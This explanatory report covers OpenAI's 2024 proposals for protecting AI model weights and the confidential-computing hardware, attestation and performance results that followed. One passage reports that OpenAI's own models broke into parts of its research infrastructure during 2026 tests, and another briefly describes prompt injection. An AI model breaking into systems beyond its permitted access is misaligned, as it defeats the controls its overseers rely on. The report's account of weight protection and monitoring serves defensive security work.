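# OpenAI's 2024 proposals for securing AI infrastructure, and what came of them

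## What OpenAI proposed in May 2024 and why

On 3 May 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a post on its website about protecting advanced AI models from theft. The post lists six security measures, ranging from new features in computer chips to guarding buildings. OpenAI presented them as additions to ordinary cybersecurity, and most of them need work from outside OpenAI, by the companies that design the chips, the companies that own the data centres and the bodies that write security standards. OpenAI mainly wanted to protect a set of files called model weights.

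### Model weights

A language model turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into words. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights against examples and leaves the developer with one or more files that contain everything the model has learned. These calculations run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).

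Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to secure weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief with the weights doesn't need the training data, the research or the thousands of GPU-years of computation used to produce them. The thief would still need accelerators to run the model on and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. RAND thought the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since many engineers have to know it and one of them could leak it from memory. A thief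 might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

A stolen copy of a model's weights is as good as the original because it consists of the same numbers, and the owner's file stays where it was. *CloakLM*, a 2026 paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, says that a competitor who obtains the weights can reuse them, train them further or sell access to them at negligible extra cost. It treats the model as the entire product for many companies.

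The owner also cannot take back a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who deliberately publish a model's weights cannot recall them after people download them, and that users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Theft would have the same result for closed models, which are on average more capable, and the thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

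RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. These findings are compatible because a model can leak without a break-in. Neither would include a theft that the victim never noticed or never disclosed.

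### Storage, transit and use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. When weights are in storage, encryption ensures that someone who steals the disk can't read the weights without the key. Encryption also protects weights in transit over a network, for instance from a storage system to the servers that will run the model.

Weights are hardest to protect while they are in use. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large models, so the machine has to decrypt the weights and hold them in memory for as long as the model runs, which for a commercial service is day and night. An intruder with administrator rights on the machine, or a dishonest employee of the company that owns it, may be able to read them. OpenAI described weights as "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used", and much of the post follows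 from that observation. Confidential computing, the technology behind the first of the six measures, is meant to protect weights in use by running programs inside a part of the machine that even its operator cannot read.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get in. OpenAI's is a few paragraphs long and describes the attackers as sophisticated, with "strategic aims". That suggests governments more than ordinary criminals, though OpenAI named no country or group. The company said it defended against such attackers every day and expected the threat to grow as AI became more strategically important.

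OpenAI's more distinctive argument was that model weights are exposed to attackers because nearly all their value comes from using them online. Serving customers requires keeping the weights on infrastructure that accepts requests from anyone with an internet connection. The weights must also be on research infrastructure so that researchers can develop new models, and attackers could reach them there by using the researchers' login credentials.

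Serving customers exposes the files more than training does. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control. Serving spreads the same unchanging files over rented accelerators and shared data centres in many locations.

OpenAI contrasted this with two kinds of valuable secret that can stay offline. One is the key of a root certificate authority, an organisation at the top of the chain of trust that web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. The authority needs this key only rarely, to vouch for the lower authorities that do the daily work, so it can keep the key permanently offline in a guarded hardware module.

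It can also split the key among several people. OpenAI mentioned Shamir's Secret Sharing, which treats the key as a secret number. To require three out of five people to recover the key, one draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point on it. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two points are compatible with every possible key.

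The other example is the cryptocurrency "cold wallet", which holds the keys to somebody's coins on a device with no internet connection.

Some keys have to work online. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that hardware already exists to guard them, but objected that this hardware performs only limited operations. Signing a message is a small calculation with a short key, whereas running a frontier model requires continuous arithmetic on files that RAND estimated to reach terabytes.

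In his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew a more hopeful lesson from the same example. Billions of people depend on root keys, and the keys stay safe because almost nobody has to handle them. Brundage argued that weights are similar, because customers and most researchers need only the model's answers and hardly anyone needs the file itself. The file is also so large that engineers can make copying it slow by designing cables and computers with "speed limits". It should therefore be possible to keep weights in something like a vault, with a few well-understood channels for questions and answers.

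This is consistent with OpenAI's point that the weights must be on connected machines, but it suggests that weights can be online without being easy to copy, and that making them hard to copy is an engineering problem. OpenAI presumably agreed, since several of the six measures make sense only on that assumption.

The threat model leaves out some dangers. One is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the target model's answers and never needs the weights. Brundage thought this was hard to prevent without making the product less useful. Another is a break-in by the developer's own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 the company's models broke into parts of its research infrastructure during tests.

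### The six measures

The table uses OpenAI's names for the measures. OpenAI did not say who should carry out each measure, so the last column is an inference from what the measure would require. An infrastructure provider is the company that owns or runs the data centre or cloud where the models run. A tenant is one customer's separated share of a cloud that many customers use.

| Measure | What it asks for | Who would have to act |
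|---|---|---|
| I. Trusted computing for AI accelerators | Accelerators prove that they are genuine, and weights stay encrypted until they reach an approved one. | Chip makers first, then infrastructure providers and OpenAI |
| II. Network and tenant isolation guarantees | Sensitive AI systems can run cut off from the internet, and neither other tenants nor unauthorised cloud staff can reach the weights. | Infrastructure providers and OpenAI |
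| III. Innovation in operational and physical security for datacenters | Data centres add new safeguards, such as remote "kill switches", to guards, access controls and round-the-clock monitoring. | Infrastructure providers, with researchers for the new methods |
| IV. AI-specific audit and compliance programs | Auditors check AI infrastructure against security standards, including new ones written for AI. | Standards bodies, auditors and infrastructure providers |
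| V. AI for cyber defense | Security teams use AI to analyse signs of attack and to speed up their work. | OpenAI, other security teams and researchers |
| VI. Resilience, redundancy, and research | Researchers look for ways around the other measures, and designers layer the controls so that one failure does not expose the weights. | Researchers and everyone who builds the systems |

Much of the list concerns trust between an AI developer and its suppliers. A developer that rents computing power stores its most valuable files on machines that another company owns, houses and repairs. OpenAI wanted protection from flaws in the provider's systems, from the provider's own technicians, and from outsiders who had bribed those technicians or stolen their passwords. Audits would give the developer some evidence that the protection was real.

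The first measure is the most technical and the one OpenAI could do least to achieve alone. OpenAI hoped for accelerators with three properties. Each chip could prove its authenticity cryptographically, a process known as attestation. Weights could stay encrypted until they were loaded onto the chip, so someone who broke into the storage system or the host computer would get only encrypted files. And because each chip would have its own cryptographic identity, a developer could encrypt weights so that only particular chips could decrypt them. This last property would also help users, whose data could stay encrypted until it reached the chip handling their request.

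OpenAI acknowledged that confidential computing for GPUs was "still nascent", with the first versions only just reaching the market. Large models would need more scale and speed than these early products offered. Confidential computing on ordinary processors had also had security holes, and OpenAI expected the GPU versions to be no better. It wrote that success was "far from given" and gave this as a reason to invest early.

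Later assessments support this caution. In 2025 Brundage reported a general view that the available features did not scale to the weights of production models, and that nobody had tested them enough to rely on them against serious attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranked confidential computing for weights and other sensitive components fourth in importance among the remaining tasks, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research.

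### What kind of document it was

The post is a call for research and investment. It includes no deadlines, budget or criteria for judging whether a measure had succeeded, and OpenAI did not promise to adopt the measures as a set. OpenAI described the newer ideas tentatively, writing that confidential computing "offers the promise" of protecting weights and that it was "eager to explore" new methods of physical security. The closing section is headed "We are building and investing to achieve these goals" but names no sums or projects. OpenAI then invited outsiders to apply for a grant or join the company.

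The fifth measure is a partial exception. OpenAI said it already used its models to analyse security data in volumes too large for human analysts. It also committed, in general terms, to applying language models to defence and to supporting independent security researchers, but it gave no figure or date against which to check the commitment.

OpenAI cited the voluntary security commitments it had already made to the White House in 2023, its Cybersecurity Grant Program for outside researchers, its third-party audits, and its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. It also sat on the executive committee of the AI Safety Initiative run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. These show that OpenAI had a security programme and outside partners, but not that any of the new hardware or isolation guarantees were in place.

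It was reasonable to publish the proposals this early. Bengio and colleagues judged that a coordinated effort could bring some security improvements fairly soon, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. A developer that waits until its models are dangerous before asking chip makers for new features will get them too late. OpenAI later linked to the post in a security paper for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments.

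### Reception

Press coverage was modest and mostly summarised the six points. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* suggested they might preview the protections for GPT-5, then OpenAI's expected next model. It also pointed to prompt injection, an application-level attack in which hostile text in a model's input makes it misbehave. Securing the infrastructure does little to prevent such attacks. Maginative's *OpenAI Calls for Evolution in AI Infrastructure Security* approved of the proposals and placed them alongside those of Anthropic, a rival developer that had long argued for stronger security at AI companies.

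The critics worried about control. Geeky Gadgets' *OpenAI moves further away from open source AI* described the post as a step away from openly shared models and warned that AI models might come to require specific hardware. It also reported that OpenAI was "now implementing" advanced encryption for its weights, but OpenAI had written only that the new technologies could allow such protection.

Matthew Berman, who covers AI on YouTube, went further in a video about the post. His description of the video, which appears on Video Highlight's *OpenAI Wants to TRACK GPUs?!* page, calls the plan "highly concerning" because only "authorized" parties would be able to train and run models. It also links to a video on regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the firms they govern.

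OpenAI did write of "authorized parties", but in a narrower sense. The owner of a model's weights would encrypt them so that only chips belonging to parties the owner had approved could decrypt them. Other chips could not decrypt those weights but could still run any other model. The post did not propose a register of GPUs or a licence to use one. The critics' worry is more plausible as a prediction, because a chip that can prove its identity to a model's owner could also prove it to a regulator or to the chip's manufacturer. OpenAI did not discuss what limits should apply to that.

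## Trusted computing for AI chips: how it works and what the hardware can do

When OpenAI's post appeared, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, was already selling a GPU with some of the features OpenAI wanted. The H100, part of its Hopper generation, had confidential computing built in. On 23 February 2024, ten weeks before OpenAI's post, NVIDIA published the general-access version of its white paper on this feature. An updated edition, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), also covers Blackwell, the next generation.

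Confidential computing began with central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a server's operating system. It requires a protected area of the machine called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which some Intel and AMD CPUs can create. In Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the TEE is a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with others. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host system never holds. NVIDIA's GPUs can extend a TEE but cannot create one alone, so a confidential GPU needs to be paired with a CPU that can.

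NVIDIA publishes few details of its side of the design. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They reconstructed the H100's workings from patents, the open-source parts of NVIDIA's drivers, and traffic they intercepted between the drivers and the chip.

### Proving that a GPU is genuine

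OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove their authenticity and integrity. To establish authenticity, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture and signs a certificate for it. Anyone can follow a chain of certificates from the chip to NVIDIA's root certificate.

Integrity depends on how the chip starts up. Its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, loads in stages, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next before running it. The chip also measures the firmware by computing hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the code. It combines these measurements with its burned-in secret to derive a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports.

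According to Gu and colleagues, an H100's report contains 64 measurement records and the firmware and driver versions. A program called a verifier checks the report by comparing the measurements with expected values that NVIDIA publishes. It also uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

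A valid report is good evidence that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running firmware NVIDIA approved. It doesn't rule out a flaw in that firmware, and it doesn't show which building the chip is in or who has access to it. The owner of the weights also has to trust NVIDIA a great deal, because it issues the certificates, publishes the expected values and runs the revocation service.

### Loading an encrypted model

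Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented server with NVIDIA GPUs. The process goes roughly as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and copies the encrypted file to the provider's storage. It puts the decryption key on a key server, a separate machine that releases keys only under set conditions. The provider's staff, or an intruder in the storage system, can copy the file but can't read it.

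2. The server starts. The GPU checks and measures its firmware, and the processor creates a confidential virtual machine and measures the software loaded into it. The provider controls the server at this stage and could load altered software, but the measurements would reveal the change. Only the developer can read the weights.

3. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that works even if somebody is listening. The two sides derive session keys from this secret, 44 of them on an H100, for different channels and directions of traffic. The processor and the GPU then each produce a signed attestation report. The developer needs both, because a genuine GPU is no protection if the virtual machine feeding it has been replaced. Nobody new can read the weights yet.

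4. A verifier checks the two reports. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a technical post of 2026, describes a service that the company runs for this purpose. The weights are still unreadable to everyone except the developer.

5. If the checks succeed, the key server sends the decryption key to the virtual machine. The security company Fortanix sells such a server, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it releases keys only after combined attestation of the processor and GPU. From this moment any program with sufficient rights inside the virtual machine can read the weights, and so can any person who can log in to it with those rights. The provider still can't.

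6. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again with a session key and places them in a "bounce buffer". This is a stretch of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host system can all reach. The host can see the encrypted data there. It can't usefully change them, because each message carries an authentication tag, and it can't resend an old message, because both ends keep count.

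7. The GPU fetches the data, checks the tags and decrypts the weights into a protected region of its own memory. A firewall in the chip stops the host from reading the region, and the GPU wipes it before anyone else can use the chip.

This comes close to meeting OpenAI's request that weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, but the weights are already readable inside the processor's virtual machine before then. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The developer therefore has to trust Intel or AMD as well as NVIDIA, and secure its own software inside the virtual machine.

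The arrangement protects weights mainly from the infrastructure provider and from anyone who has taken over the provider's systems. It does much less against an attacker using a researcher's stolen login, which OpenAI also described as a danger. If the researcher's account can read the weights inside the virtual machine, the attacker can too, and every attestation check will still succeed.

The design covers only some physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" in its scope, such as attaching a device to the connection between processor and GPU to record the traffic, but exclude sophisticated ones. According to Gu and colleagues, sophisticated attacks include opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or memory, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

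### Encrypting weights or data for particular GPUs

OpenAI's remaining request was for weights that only chips belonging to approved parties could decrypt. The H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, has no permanent encryption key. Such a key in every GPU would be the obvious way to meet the request, because a developer could lock a file to one chip and send it by any route. The H100's permanent key signs certificates, its attestation key signs reports, and the session keys that encrypt data are temporary and disappear when the GPU resets.

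A developer can get much the same result through the key server. Each GPU's certificate identifies the individual chip, so the server could release the key only to chips on an approved list. Because the server enforces this restriction, rather than the encrypted file itself, someone who steals the key from the server or changes the list could decrypt the file on other chips.

Users' data can take a similar route. A user's device would check the attestation reports, then encrypt a prompt so that only the attested virtual machine could decrypt it. The virtual machine would pass the prompt to the GPU through the encrypted channel. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so the checks need not delay each request.

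### Why one protected GPU is not enough

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone need at least 13 GPUs, or 25 at two bytes per parameter. A working service needs more, because the GPUs also have to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress.

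GPUs that share a model constantly exchange results over fast links, which NVIDIA calls NVLink. In normal use, most of this traffic is intermediate results rather than the model's weights, but it is still sensitive because it derives from users' data and because researchers have reconstructed models by eavesdropping on other connections inside a computer. An attacker who can reach the links could also alter the traffic. Protecting each GPU separately therefore leaves the links between them unprotected, and NVIDIA has secured these in stages.

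### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The first software for the H100 allowed only one GPU in each confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode that puts all eight GPUs of a server into one virtual machine. The mode is called Protected PCIe, after the standard connection between processor and GPU, and NVIDIA announced its general availability with version 12.8 of CUDA, its programming software. Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, not traffic between GPUs. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little to hold the trillion-parameter model.

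Blackwell also encrypts the links between GPUs, in groups of up to eight. Its B200 chip has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights in the example fit on six chips. At two bytes per parameter, they would need eleven chips, which is more than one protected group can hold.

Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the protected group to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes it as a single security domain containing 72 GPUs and 36 processors. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection that carries data between the chips. Hopper and Blackwell systems rely on Intel or AMD for the processor's TEE, but NVIDIA's new Vera processor includes confidential computing, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. A developer using it would have one fewer chip company to trust. In June 2026, GamesBeat's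 *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported that the main system builders were in full-scale production.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the contents of GPU memory, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the processor cores inside the GPU's package. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, report that Hopper leaves this memory unencrypted and that Blackwell's B100 encrypts it, though they had no B100 with confidential computing to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured speed, not security.

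NVIDIA's white paper doesn't clearly support the claim that Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur list encrypted NVLink as a Blackwell feature, but not encrypted memory. They do mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could suggest memory encryption. But that sentence also covers Hopper, where both Gu and colleagues and Chrapek and colleagues found none. Elsewhere they describe the GPU decrypting data as it enters protected memory. The safest reading is that both generations control access to GPU memory and that encryption of its contents on Blackwell is unconfirmed. NVIDIA's product page for Vera Rubin uses the word "protects" for memory, which could also mean either access control or encryption.

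The firewall already blocks the host's software, so the difference matters only against an attacker who can physically reach the memory inside the package. A developer worried about governments, which might have both the equipment and access to the building, has reason to ask NVIDIA for an explicit answer.

| Generation | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | GPU memory | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
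| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Access blocked, contents not encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Access blocked, encryption of contents unconfirmed | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | "Protected", encryption of contents unconfirmed | 72 GPUs |

Another gap is in support for a newer set of standards, often called trusted I/O, that would let an approved GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly instead of going through the bounce buffer. The hardware would encrypt the connection. Blackwell has the circuitry for this, and the white paper presents it as an option where the processor and software support it. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver that both Hopper and Blackwell still used only the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that their system did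 not yet support trusted I/O. Trusted I/O should make transfers faster, but by itself it would not keep readable weights out of the virtual machine.

NVIDIA has also begun to offer confidential computing without virtual machines. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the 21 October 2026 launch of Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers owned by someone else. NVIDIA says that the model's owner operates and checks the whole environment, and that the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This is very close to the situation OpenAI described in 2024.

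There is much less evidence about other accelerators. In 2025 Chrapek and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA's was the only accelerator TEE entering the market on a large scale, although researchers had published designs for other kinds of AI chip. AMD processors provide the CPU's part of the protection in many confidential NVIDIA systems, and AMD's SEV-TIO technology is meant to let outside devices join a confidential virtual machine, but neither fact shows that AMD's own GPUs have an equivalent TEE. Google Cloud rents out confidential H100s, but that doesn't show whether Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, have one. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, does.

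elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that model weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre that holds a copy. If a developer runs one model on several kinds of hardware, even perfect protection on NVIDIA's GPUs would not protect a second copy on an accelerator that lacks it.

### What the protection costs in speed

Measurements made since OpenAI's post show that the loss of speed can be small within one server, but only with the right software.

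Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran Llama2 7B, a small open model, with confidential computing on and off. Throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, was 4.4% to 7.5% lower with it on. The loss shrank as they processed more requests together or used longer inputs, because the GPU then did more calculation for each exchange with the CPU. The model fit easily on this one GPU, so the test involved no traffic between GPUs.

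They also ran Llama2 models on Intel processors alone. On a single processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with an unprotected machine, and increased latency, the wait for each token, by under 20%. Part of this overhead comes with using any virtual machine. Spreading the work over two processors raised the overhead to between 12% and 24%, partly because the hardware had to encrypt everything passing between them. For small models with few simultaneous requests, confidential GPUs sometimes cost more per token than processors, up to twice as much. The processors' price advantage disappeared at around 128 simultaneous requests, so they are not an alternative for a large commercial service.

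Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran a more detailed study on a server with eight B200s. They ran each test twice on the same machine with the same files, changing only the confidential settings of the GPU and virtual machine. Their main test, which they repeated five times with each setting, used MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model. It sent 32 simultaneous requests, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. With the confidential settings on, throughput fell by 1.5% on four GPUs, and by 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions on eight.

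Those results depended on careful configuration. Confidential computing reduced the throughput of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by 34% to 39% on one B200 running the standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models. With 64 simultaneous requests, the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. A developer who turned on confidential computing without adjusting anything else might reasonably conclude that it was too slow to be practical.

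| Hardware and software | Model | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
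| B300 server, modified software | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Eight B200s, training | Two models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | About 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The calculations themselves hardly slow down at all. The cost comes from communication, in three main forms.

The first is the delay in giving the GPU instructions. The processor sends it a stream of small tasks, and encrypting the command channel raised the time to submit one from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. These delays add up because a model generates text one token at a time, and each step can involve some 180 submissions. In an artificial test of such a step, confidential computing made it take 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as a single task, the step took only 4% longer than without protection. Real serving programs can't always record everything,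 so their slowdown falls somewhere in between.

Most of the 34–39% loss came from waiting. After each step the GPU sends the new token back to the processor. Normally it starts the next step at once, but in confidential mode the standard software made it wait for the transfer to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the transfer to a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. On one GPU, this cut the time per token from 8.7 milliseconds to 5.6, the same as without protection. They noted in June 2026 that the main serving programs did not yet include the change as standard.

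Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. Encryption reduced the links' bandwidth by 10% to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The effect depends on the request. GPUs exchange large amounts of data while processing a prompt and have to wait for it to arrive, but the exchanges are small and mostly happen in the background while they generate the answer. For prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4% with 256-token answers but about 1%, in a single run, with 2,048-token answers.

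The way engineers divide a model among GPUs also affects the loss. In a set of tests with short answers, Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax's attention layers, the parts that relate each word to the others, across GPUs. The loss grew from 9.0% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, they kept a full copy of those layers on every GPU, which removed much of the traffic between GPUs, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Copying the layers uses more memory, however.

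NVIDIA's own figures are similar, but they are worse than its headline claim. The company advertises "98% of performance" for its B300, a later Blackwell chip. Its table lists 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, with throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%. Only two of the 14 reach 98%, and the average loss is just under 4%. The tests also used modified versions of the serving software. A 4% loss is still small, and it is probably a better figure for planning than the advertised 2%.

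Loading the model, which happens only at start-up, also becomes slower. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers from processor to GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. If eight GPUs each loaded an eighth of a 1-terabyte model in parallel, loading would take between 13 and 36 seconds instead of about 2.5. They did not measure how long attestation takes.

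Training slows down more than serving. On eight B200s, each training step took 11% to 13% longer, entirely because traffic between GPUs was encrypted. With a compact 8-bit number format, each step took 24% longer. An 11% to 13% increase would add roughly $9 million to $10 million to a training run costing $78 million, RAND's figure for GPT-4. However, frontier training uses thousands of GPUs in many servers, and the overhead there could be quite different.

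The largest unmeasured slowdown is in traffic between servers. On current Blackwell systems, confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data must pass through the CPUs and the slow encrypted buffers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a cap of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. The slower traffic also affects services that read prompts on one set of GPUs and write answers on another, because they need to move a lot of data between the two quickly. Asad and Grunseid did not test such a service.

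In 2025, Brundage reported the view that confidential computing could not scale to production models. That view therefore looks too pessimistic for models that fit on eight Blackwell GPUs, though it may still be right for models that need several servers. Vera Rubin could raise the limit from eight GPUs to 72. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" across the whole rack, but its product page gives no measurements to support this.

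## How AI companies have used trusted computing since 2024

AI companies have mostly used trusted computing to prevent themselves from seeing users' data. OpenAI's 2024 post mentioned that use, but focused more on hiding model weights from the companies that run data centres and from anyone who breaks in. The same chips and attestation can serve both purposes, but a company can do one without the other. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) on running models inside TEEs, distinguishes between the two uses throughout.

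| Party | Hiding users' data from the AI company | Hiding weights from the infrastructure provider or a thief |
|---|---|---|
| User | Owns the data | Not trusted |
| AI company | Not trusted | Owns the weights |
| Infrastructure provider | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Chip makers | Trusted | Trusted |
| Whoever builds the software inside the TEE | Trusted, unless the user can check the software | Trusted, unless the AI company can check the software |

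A party is "trusted" here if it could expose the secret by being dishonest or careless. A flaw in the chip would expose both prompts and weights, and so would a leak in the software, which has to handle them in readable form.

### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI introduced Private Inference, a service for hiding users' data, on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its developer conference. It began testing the service with a small group of business customers on 25 November. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI processes prompts and answers inside "attested confidential environments", where in theory not even its own engineers can read them.

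The service is in early (alpha) testing. Companies can register their interest, and OpenAI is adding confidential computing capacity for a wider release, but it has given no date. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on OpenAI's product page, reports that OpenAI has not announced a price. In a job advertisement for its Private Computing team, OpenAI says it will also use confidential computing in products including ChatGPT and future consumer devices, so that users' data stay private "even from OpenAI".

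Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 identifies the chips, the owner of the data centres or the number of GPUs that share a protected group. That number would indicate whether OpenAI's largest models can run this way. It is unclear whether customers can inspect the program that handles their prompts. Attestation can prove that a particular program is running, but customers who can't examine the program have to trust OpenAI's description of what the program does with their data.

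Private Inference might also protect weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that if a company decrypts its weights only inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same defences to steal the weights as to read the prompts. But OpenAI was testing the service with only a few customers, so nearly everyone else must have been using copies of its models outside it, and a thief could target those copies instead.

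### Checking for misuse without reading prompts

If a company can't read its customers' prompts, its staff can't check them for signs of a planned cyberattack. OpenAI's solution is a companion system called Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*.

OpenAI already had automated checks that judged each interaction separately, but some misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, such as when someone keeps probing the safeguards or spreads an attack over many accounts. Private Safety Processing uses software to search related interactions for suspicious patterns while the content stays on servers the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. OpenAI sees only the category and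 severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because the law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI did not explain in August how its software could read text encrypted with keys its staff don't have. The text has to be decrypted somewhere, and a TEE would be the natural place. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk by OpenAI's Private Stack team lead, Tetali, proposes supporting safety checks with confidential computing and attestation. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because each new version changes the measurements that a customer's verifier checks. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September.

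Anthropic was stricter at first, requiring businesses that used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September it announced a scheme that, according to 凤凰网, stores the data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends warnings straight to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't review the content. Giving customers control of stored data is a different protection from running the model inside a TEE.

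### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

The 2025 white paper focuses much more on weights. It sets out design principles and a reference design, but Anthropic did not present it as a description of its own systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host computer, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. A small program inside the TEE fetches the weights, decrypts them and runs the model.

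That program also needs an accelerator. Some accelerators can create a TEE themselves, which the white paper calls native support. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the server's processor passes along data it can't read. NVIDIA's H100 doesn't meet this standard because the weights are readable in the processor's TEE before they reach the accelerator.

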